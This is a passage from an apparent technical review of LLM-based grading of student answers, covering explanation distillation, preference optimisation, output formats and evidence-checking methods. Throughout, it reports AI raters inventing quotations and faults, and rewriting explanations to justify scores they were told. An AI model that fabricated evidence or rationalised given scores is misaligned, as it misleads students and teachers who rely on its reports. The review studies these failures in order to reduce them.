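Two doctoral students in computer science checked explanations for 219 answers. They judged that the small rater correctly identified which points of the mark scheme an answer contained in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for ChatGPT. The small rater's scores also agreed more closely with human scores (a QWK of 0.72 against 0.64). So distillation doesn't necessarily pass on all of a teacher's errors. But the students agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46), and some of the small rater's advantage probably came from greater exposure to the scoring standard, since ChatGPT was given only a few examples.

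AERA did much worse in a later test. In *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees for Generating Rationale*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) checked 30 answers and judged that AERA had matched the points correctly in only 37 per cent of them. Their sample also included answers to two private exam questions, each with only a few hundred training answers. On one of these questions, AERA's QWK was about zero.

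They also published two of AERA's fabricated quotations. In one case, a student who had confused the steps of protein synthesis wrote that mRNA "will send a message to tRNA". AERA awarded a mark for the words "mRNA is sent to the ribosomes". The student hadn't written those words, but they closely resemble a point in the mark scheme. In the other case, AERA quoted a student as mentioning water when the student had written "vinegar". Training on explanations full of quotations had taught the small rater to produce quotations, but not to copy them reliably from the student's answer.

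### A teacher who already knows the score

ChatGPT gave the right score to only 3,121 of the 5,235 answers in AERA's training data, or about 60 per cent. When the researchers discarded the rest, the small rater's QWK fell from 0.72 to 0.61. So where ChatGPT was confident and its score differed from the human score by more than one point, they treated the human score as a possible error and corrected it. In other cases, they told ChatGPT the human score and asked for a new explanation.

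Giving the teacher a score and asking it to explain that score is a natural way to get explanations that match the scores, but the teacher then has to find something that justifies the score instead of reading the answer to decide what it deserves.

One example comes from a question about what a reader would need to know to repeat an experiment with vinegar. A student wrote that the data should include "how much of the solution was poored". ChatGPT gave this one mark and quoted the phrase. When told that the score was 0, it wrote instead that the response contained little or no accurate or relevant information, which is the mark scheme's description of a 0. But the mark scheme lists the amount of vinegar as a valid point, so the human score of 0 looks wrong. The AERA paper presents the new explanation as an improvement, even though the explanation is vague and false about what the student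 wrote.

ChatGPT also changed its explanation when it was told a higher score. It first gave another student 2 marks and objected that the description of active transport was inaccurate. When told that the score was 3, it credited the same description and did not repeat the objection.

When a human score is wrong, the teacher model may have no true explanation to write for it. One answer in the data breaks off after "you would need to", before naming anything, yet its human score is 3 out of 3. A teacher that had to justify this score could only invent three pieces of information or write in generalities. AERA's correction step caught this case because ChatGPT's own score was 0, but it would miss an error of a single mark. *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* acknowledges that wrong labels can force ChatGPT to write explanations that don't make sense.

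The small rater's training data doesn't show that the teacher worked backwards from the score. It pairs an answer that mentions the amount of vinegar with an explanation saying the answer contains nothing relevant, and the loss rewards reproducing that explanation exactly. Checking that rationales are consistent with scores wouldn't remove such examples.

In *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) used Llama 3.1 70B as the teacher for their essay-scoring system, RaDME. The teacher received each essay with its human scores for qualities such as organisation and word choice, and wrote one sentence to justify each score. A rater with 770 million parameters then learned to write each score followed by its justification.

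Adding the explanations to training raised the small rater's average QWK from 0.664 to 0.711. GPT-4o compared 1,000 pairs of explanations and judged the small rater's at least as accurate as the teacher's in 66.7 per cent of cases. The small rater therefore imitates its teacher well, but if the teacher invents errors, an explanation as good as the teacher's may invent them too.

Do and colleagues also report that the teacher's explanations improved when it was given the scores, including on "accuracy", which in that test meant how correctly the explanation justified the assigned score. A teacher that has been given the score has an obvious advantage on that measure, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that the faults it lists are real.

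One of their examples shows the risk. The teacher knew that an essay about mooring airships had a score of 2 for language, and it listed "if the shell broke, the dirigible could hurt many people" among the essay's grammatical errors. The quotation may well be exact, but it contains no grammatical error.

### Choosing explanations by their scores

Researchers can also use the human score to select explanations after the teacher has written them. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 decide separately, for each point in the mark scheme, whether the student had made it. They sampled each decision ten times. Where the samples disagreed, they branched the decisions into a *thought tree*, in which each path was one complete set of decisions. A short program added up the marks for each path, and GPT-4 turned the path into an explanation. They trained the small rater, Mixtral 8x7B, on the path whose score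 was closest to the human score.

GPT-4 wasn't given the human score when it made its decisions, so they weren't adjusted to match it. But wrong decisions can still produce the right total. For the spoon answer, a path that credits heat moving fast and *equal temperature* gives the correct two marks, even though the student wrote the opposite about temperature.

How often this happens depends on how accurate the decisions are. Suppose each of the three decisions about the spoon answer is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The correct path has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729, and the two wrong paths that also give two marks have a combined probability of 0.018, so about 2 per cent of the sampled paths with the right total would be wrong. If each decision is right 70 per cent of the time, the figure is 27 per cent.

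Li and colleagues partly guarded against this. When several paths gave the right score, GPT-4 saw the student's answer and the competing explanations and chose the most accurate explanation. However, GPT-4 had also been asked to justify every yes or no with a few words from the answer. After a mistaken yes, it therefore had to justify a wrong judgment, as a teacher with a wrong score does, but on a smaller scale.

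Next came *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other:

> loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))])

π₀ is the model before this stage, β sets how sensitive the loss is to changes from π₀, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen explanation's probability, relative to its probability under π₀, rises compared with the rejected explanation's. The chosen explanations came from paths with the right score and the rejected ones from paths with the wrong score, so grounding affected the choice only where it affected the score.

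On the 30 answers that people checked, the final rater matched the points correctly in 83 per cent of cases, and every correct score came with a meaningful explanation. Most of its errors came from reading too much into an answer, such as treating "higher temperature of water" as a reference to global warming. Its QWK was 0.825, up from 0.783 before DPO.

We can't tell whether DPO also improved the explanations, because people didn't compare them before and after that stage. GPT-4 did, and it preferred the later version every time, even though it described some of the pairs as identical, so its preferences don't measure the quality of the explanations.

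Trivedi and colleagues applied DPO to a judge's own output. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on scores with explanations, using data that *FeedEval* describes as generated by GPT-4. The judge then generated ten judgments for each training example, each with an explanation and a score. The researchers paired a preferred judgment that had the correct score with a rejected one whose score was at least two points off. No one checked whether the preferred explanation accurately described the answer.

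Human annotators preferred the final judge's explanations to those of the first fine-tuned version in 55 per cent of cases, and to those of a judge fine-tuned on its own best-scoring outputs in 69 per cent. The first result is only slightly better than chance, and annotators may have preferred explanations for their fluency rather than their grounding. Still, these results show no sign of the steep decline that Jin and colleagues saw in their essay rater. The judge had just learned from written explanations, and DPO used only about 5,500 examples, so there may have been too little training for the explanations to deteriorate.

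The researchers also tried selecting explanations for quality by having the judge grade its own judgments. This worked less well than selecting by score, because the judge favoured judgments that awarded higher scores.

Their results suggest that training on explanations may lower accuracy. On Reward Bench, a test of choosing between answers, the judge trained only on scores reached 0.72, while the one fine-tuned on scores and explanations reached 0.69. DPO then raised the second judge's accuracy to 0.76. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the initial drop to dilution. If an explanation has 99 tokens and the score has one, the score supplies only one of the 100 terms in the training loss. RaDME gained accuracy from explanations despite this, perhaps partly because its explanations were single sentences.

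### Filtering the explanations before training

A more direct remedy is to check the training explanations and remove the bad ones. Hsu and colleagues did this for quotations by discarding examples whose citations didn't match the source word for word. That rule would have caught AERA's "water" if it had been in the training data, but it wouldn't catch an explanation that quotes a real sentence and wrongly calls it a grammatical error.

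In FeedEval, GPT-5.1 writes eight pieces of feedback on each quality of an essay, and three trained evaluators grade them for specificity, helpfulness and validity. The piece with the highest average grade becomes the training target for a rater with about 8 billion parameters.

The specificity evaluator was trained on examples in which GPT-4o had listed the essay passages that each piece of feedback quoted. The feedback's specificity was the F1 of two shares: the share of feedback sentences that refer to the essay and the share of essay sentences that the feedback refers to. If three of four feedback sentences refer to the essay and they cover five of its 20 sentences, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so specificity is 0.375. Citing more of the essay raises the score, which discourages vagueness, but the formula doesn't measure whether the comment on a quoted passage is correct.

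Validity does not cover that, although it concerns whether the feedback diagnoses the essay accurately. The validity evaluator receives the feedback and the official description of the essay's score level, but not the essay itself, and estimates whether the feedback follows from the description. Feedback that paraphrases the description would therefore score well, as it would under the reward that Li and Pan used.

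FeedEval's method of combining grades may also give validity less influence than the other two. It converts each evaluator's eight grades into shares that sum to 1, in proportion to *e* raised to the power of each grade. Validity is a probability, so its grades lie between 0 and 1, and a piece of feedback graded 1 gets a share of only 0.28 even if the other seven are graded 0. Specificity grades are not limited to that range, so a piece graded five points above seven tied others gets a share of 0.95.

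FeedEval reports that its evaluations agreed closely with those of education experts, and that raters trained on the highest-graded feedback scored essays more accurately than raters trained on the lowest-graded. The benefit over unfiltered feedback is probably smaller, since most unfiltered feedback would fall in between.

Ley and colleagues instead filtered for faithfulness, fine-tuning each model on the examples of its own reasoning that had most influenced its answers. On logic questions, this raised GPT-3.5's faithfulness score from 0.40 to 0.51, while training on answers alone gave 0.38. For Llama 3 8B, the same filter produced only 0.44, well below the 0.65 it reached with answers alone. Choosing faithful examples does not guarantee that a model will learn to be faithful, because it imitates the wording of the examples and not the process that made them faithful.

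### Finding more faults and inventing more

InstructScore, a small rater from 2023 that learned from error reports written by GPT-4, shows why filters need to look for invented faults in particular. Its developers catalogued failures in its reports, including errors located in words that the rated text didn't contain and explanations that didn't fit the stated type of error.

In 2024, OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. These critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that weren't there. OpenAI could trade off missed bugs against false alarms by adjusting how it searched for critiques. People working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

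## Output formats that tie the score to quoted evidence

A developer can also change what the rater has to write. The simplest choice is whether the score comes before or after the explanation. Stricter formats require the rater to provide quotations before any score, or to list findings from which a program calculates the score.

### Score first or explanation first

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the input and the tokens before it. If the score *s* comes before the explanation *r*, the probability of the whole output is

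> π(s, r | x) = π(s | x) × π(r | x, s)

In this order the explanation can't influence the score but can be influenced by it, which puts the rater in the same position as a teacher model that receives a score and has to find reasons for it. If the explanation comes first, it can influence the score but may not. For example, many raters kept their scores after experimenters added a "critical error" to their lists. The explanation can be false in either order, because a rater can invent the remark about wood making its own heat before or after deducting a mark.

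The order also changes the effect of score-only reinforcement learning. If the score comes first, the reward is already fixed when the explanation begins, so every explanation that could follow a given score earns the same reward. Summed over those explanations, their part of the gradient is zero:

> Σ π(r | x, s) × reward(s) × ∇log π(r | x, s) = 0

The reward then does not depend on whether the explanation is vague or grounded. This removes the pressure towards easy cues, but it also removes the improvement that Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts when grounded explanations lead to better scores. The explanation can still drift during training, by chance or because the same weights produce the score.

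### Three output orders compared

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study from September 2026, compares three formats: a critique followed by a verdict, a verdict followed by a critique, and a verdict alone. Two judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against one criterion at a time. The researchers didn't train the judges, but they used the verdicts as rewards to train two small chatbots. A larger model then graded the chatbots on four test sets. The two judges, two chatbots and four test sets gave 16 comparisons.

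Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best or joint best chatbot in 12 of the 16 cases.

| Judge | Critique, then verdict | Verdict only | Verdict, then critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |

The order of critique and verdict mattered for the weaker judge but made almost no difference for the stronger one. The researchers suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique, which then anchors its verdict. This fits the finding that the weaker judge did better with no critique than with a critique first. But it did better still with a critique after the verdict, and anchoring can't explain that improvement, because neither format puts a critique before the verdict. More than half of the total gain from moving the critique after the verdict must therefore come from something else, such as the wording of the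 instructions or chance. Jin and Chen also found that just asking for an explanation changed a model's verdicts on code.

Another test with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and judge was less encouraging. The verdict-first format beat the critique-first one on three of four test sets, but by no more than 0.009, and it lost by 0.035 on the fourth.

Critiques supported their verdicts more often in the verdict-first format in seven of eight settings, as rated by an auditing model. We'd expect this if judges write reasons to fit a verdict they have already given, so it isn't evidence that the reasons influenced the verdicts. Verdict-first judges were also the most accurate in five of the eight settings. They passed more of the answers that met a criterion than critique-first judges did, but also more of those that didn't.

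Checking all the criteria in one response took less compute but lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the weaker judge's critiques much less consistent with its verdicts. A long checklist may therefore work better as separate questions.

### Leaving out the explanation

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the verdict didn't reverse when the order did. The judges normally wrote an explanation before the verdict, and they generally became less consistent when told to give only the verdict. On hard comparisons, where one model had written all six answers, Qwen3 30B got 52 per cent worse, while some stronger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

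Here the weaker models needed the explanation, whereas the weaker judge in the September study did better when it gave its verdict without explaining first. The tasks may account for this difference, since comparing two long, similar answers takes more reasoning than checking one criterion. The studies also measured different things, consistency and accuracy, and a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. Neither result shows whether the explanations described the answers correctly.

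Feng and colleagues got a further improvement by having a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1 per cent. A judge that chooses new criteria for each pair can pick ones that suit its verdict, which is harder when the criteria are fixed in advance.

### The same summaries under different labels

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal's team tested whether verdicts and explanations depend on information irrelevant to the texts' quality. In each condition, judges made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In the main tests, the same language model had written both summaries, and they were about equally good. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a good judge should nearly always have answered "tie", which the prompt allowed.

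The summaries stayed the same while the labels changed across five conditions:

- **Hidden:** no labels.
- **True:** summary 1 had a label saying that it came from a language model, and summary 2 one saying that it came from an older program that extracts sentences. (In the main tests, only the first label was actually true.)
- **Swapped:** the same two labels the other way round.
- **Placebo:** a badge that looked credible but carried no information.
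- **Revealed:** swapped labels first, then the true ones, to see whether the judge would revise its verdict.

The table shows how often five judges chose summary 1, out of 1,000 comparisons, when they simply gave a verdict and a short explanation.

| Judge | Hidden | True | Swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
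| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges chose summary 2 in all the other cases and never answered "tie". Both the true and the swapped labels moved them strongly towards summary 1. If they had favoured whichever summary was labelled as a language model's, the swapped labels should have moved them towards summary 2 instead. Perhaps any label strengthened a preference for the summary numbered 1. When the researchers revealed the true labels after the swapped ones, the judges changed 76 to 85 per cent of their verdicts.

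The measurements of the explanations are harder to trust. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the researchers compared the explanations written with and without labels:

> explanation shift = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

The reported shifts average about 0.75 to 0.81. By this formula, the cosine similarities would have to be between −0.5 and −0.62, which is hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The figures may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. The paper also measures whether an explanation is closer in meaning to a description of the kind of summary the label favours or of the other kind. Mistral scored highest, at about 0.43, but explanations that leaned either way at random would score 0.5.

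### Freezing the evidence before scoring

The team's remedy, which it calls Proof-Before-Preference, is an *evidence lock*:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and cites the passage behind each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. The notes are now frozen, and the judge may not edit them.
3. The judge uses only the notes to give each summary a score from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
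4. The scores are added up to produce the verdict, and the judge justifies it in one sentence that refers to the notes.

With the lock, the judges answered "tie" in 824 to 937 of the 1,000 comparisons with hidden labels, 825 to 925 with true labels, 823 to 923 with swapped labels and 816 to 928 with placebo labels. They split their remaining choices almost evenly between the two summaries. The judges changed only 5 to 22 per cent of their verdicts after seeing the true labels.

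An intermediate version, which listed the four criteria but had no lock, produced 710 to 840 ties with hidden labels but only 76 to 215 with true ones. So the lock did more than encourage judges to call ties.

The researchers also padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. The ranges below cover the five judges.

| Effect of padding | Direct verdict | Criteria, no lock | Evidence lock |
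|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary | 4–11% | 9–14% | 0–2% |
| Explanation shift when the verdict stayed the same | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Explanations whose language matched the cue | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

Listing criteria without a lock made the judges *more* susceptible than asking for a direct verdict did, perhaps because criteria such as completeness could justify rewarding length. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone affected the verdicts similarly.

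The main problem with these results is that a judge that always answered "tie" would look almost perfect. The paper reports that judges nearly always preferred a language model's summary to one made by an extractive program, but it doesn't report this result separately for judges using the evidence lock, so we don't know whether those judges still detect real differences. Even in the padding test, a tie isn't clearly the best answer, since a judge that favors conciseness should prefer the summary without padding.

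The lock also changes several things at once: the notes come first, they cite passages, and the verdict comes from adding up scores. The study can't show which of these helped. The published prompt tells the judge to score from the notes but also includes the summaries and labels, so the judge could still use those. The researchers don't report checking whether the cited passages existed, and they give no confidence intervals.

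### Calculating the score from a list

Some systems calculate the score from the listed errors, so they rely less on the rater's compliance. *TIGERScore* (2023) introduced a model that lists the errors in a text, explains each one and assigns it a penalty. The score is zero minus the penalties, so a text with two errors with penalties of 4 and 1 scores −5, and deleting the first error changes the score to −1. The score therefore always depends on the list, which was not true of the raters whose error lists Terentowicz and colleagues edited. The list may still be wrong, because a model that has already identified a text as poor can add invented errors until the score is low enough.

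*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides scoring between two prompts. The first extracts the components that the marking criteria mention and records them in a fixed format. For a science question, it records whether the student drew a valid conclusion, how many improvements the student suggested to the experiment's design, and how many to the validity of its results. The second prompt assigns the score using this record, the criteria and the student's original answer.

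A program could have calculated this score, because the criteria award 3 points for a valid conclusion and two improvements, 2 points for a conclusion and one improvement, and so on. AutoSCORE instead uses a model that can still see the answer, so the second step can correct a bad extraction but can also ignore a good one. Corrections would sometimes be needed, since the extracted number of design improvements matched human annotations for 71.7 per cent of answers, and the number of validity improvements for 89.5 per cent.

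The table shows QWK for direct scoring and then for AutoSCORE.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science answers | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.533 → 0.504 | 0.150 → 0.261 |
| Biology answers | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.704 → 0.660 | 0.087 → 0.063 |
| English answers | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.422 → 0.490 | 0.354 → 0.447 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.428 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.193 |

Agreement rose in nine of the 12 cases, most consistently on English answers and essays. Wang, Ding and colleagues suggest that on simple questions, where the marker mostly counts points, extraction mistakes can outweigh the benefit. AutoSCORE also took longer per answer with every model they timed.

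*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later compared AutoSCORE with direct scoring on four other datasets, using four models. AutoSCORE agreed less well with human scores in 12 of the 16 cases. The researchers were testing it as a competitor to their own system, RULERS, and may have tuned it less carefully than its developers would have. Still, someone building a scoring system can't assume that extracting the evidence first will improve the scores.

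RULERS turns the marking criteria into a checklist once and then uses the same checklist for every text. For each item, the rater answers 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where it can. The system then averages the answers for each quality, such as organisation:

> average = sum of the answers ÷ (2 × number of items)

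For the spoon answer, a checklist with the mark scheme's three points would give 2, 2 and 0. The total is 4 out of 6, or 0.67, which converts to 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. As written, the formula doesn't include the result of the evidence check, so an item whose quotation fails the check can still count towards the total.

After computing this average, RULERS fits a statistical model to 200 human-scored texts so that its final scores match the human scale and distribution. This makes the scores more accurate but harder to trace, because a student can no longer add up the checklist and get the grade. On one set of essays, GPT-4o mini reached a QWK of 0.708 with RULERS and 0.458 with direct scoring. Adjusting the direct scores in the same way raised their QWK to 0.541, so the adjustment explains part of the gain but not most of it.

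Hong and colleagues also measured the effect of removing only the evidence requirement. QWK fell from 0.708 to 0.683 on those essays and by 0.020 to 0.052 on the other three datasets. The margins of error are large enough that the true benefit of the requirement could be close to zero. But there's no sign that citing and checking evidence makes scores less accurate, which is encouraging for anyone who wants traceability. The main drawback is computing time, since RULERS produces more text than direct scoring.

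Xu and Corter (2026), in *Graph RAG for Automated Short Answer Grading with Feedback*, tie scores to a different source, a set of short facts about the subject that instructors compile and the system stores as a graph of linked items. The rater retrieves facts from this graph and bases its scores and feedback on them. The scores were about as accurate as with ordinary text retrieval and generally more accurate than those of a fine-tuned model. A teacher can use the retrieved facts to check whether the feedback is right about the subject, but not whether it is right about the student's answer, since a link to the fact that metal conducts heat quickly is no evidence that the student wrote it.

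### Exact quotations that don't support the score

A program can confirm that a quotation is exact, but not that it's relevant. Suppose a rater credits our student with knowing that both spoons are at the same temperature, and cites "The metal spoon is colder than the wooden one". The quotation passes any matching test, yet it shows that the student believes the opposite. A person or another model has to compare the quotation with the rater's claim to catch this.

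When a format requires quotations, a fair summary can also count as a misquotation. In one of AutoSCORE's examples, a student wrote that an author "quickly changes the tone to show that he is still taking the article seriously". The extracted component is "Then quickly changes the tone to show seriousness." This summarizes the student's words fairly, but an exact-match check would reject it.

Some good reasons for a score, such as a missing point or poor organisation, can't be shown by quoting a single passage. RULERS allows different kinds of evidence for different checklist items. This is more sensible than requiring a quotation for each, but it makes some of the evidence harder to check automatically.

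### Formats combined with score training

Nearly all of these results come from prompted models. The September study trained chatbots but not judges, and the tests of the evidence lock, AutoSCORE and RULERS didn't train the raters either. *TIGERScore*'s model learned to write error lists, which isn't score-only training. We therefore don't know whether these formats would prevent the decline in explanations that the Qwen team and Jin and colleagues found.

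*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from a rater trained to write its reasoning, then an explanation, then a label for whether a document supports a claim. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on filtered explanations, then used GRPO. Their ablations include a version rewarded only for correct labels and valid formatting.

| Training | Label accuracy (F1) | Explanation quality |
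|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for labels | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for labels and explanations | 86.4 | 90.4 |

Rewarding only the labels didn't make the explanations worse. Unlike the essay rater, this model had just learned from written explanations, and training penalised it for moving away from its starting version. Either of these could have protected the explanations, so we can't attribute the result to the format. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and only when the label was right, so an increase in fabricated references could also have gone unnoticed.

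The explanation reward depends on whether an untrained model chooses the right label when given the document, the claim and the explanation. An explanation that only says "the document doesn't support this claim" might pass, because it reveals the label. Si and colleagues also found that asking other models to explain before answering had little or no effect on their accuracy.

Calculating the score from a list would change the incentives in score-only training more than the order does, because the score would depend entirely on the list. But any list with the right total would earn the same reward, just as wrong decisions in a thought tree can add up to the right score. A developer could discourage invented quotations by withholding the reward whenever a quotation doesn't appear in the student's answer, but this wouldn't discourage exact quotations that don't support the points they are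 cited for.
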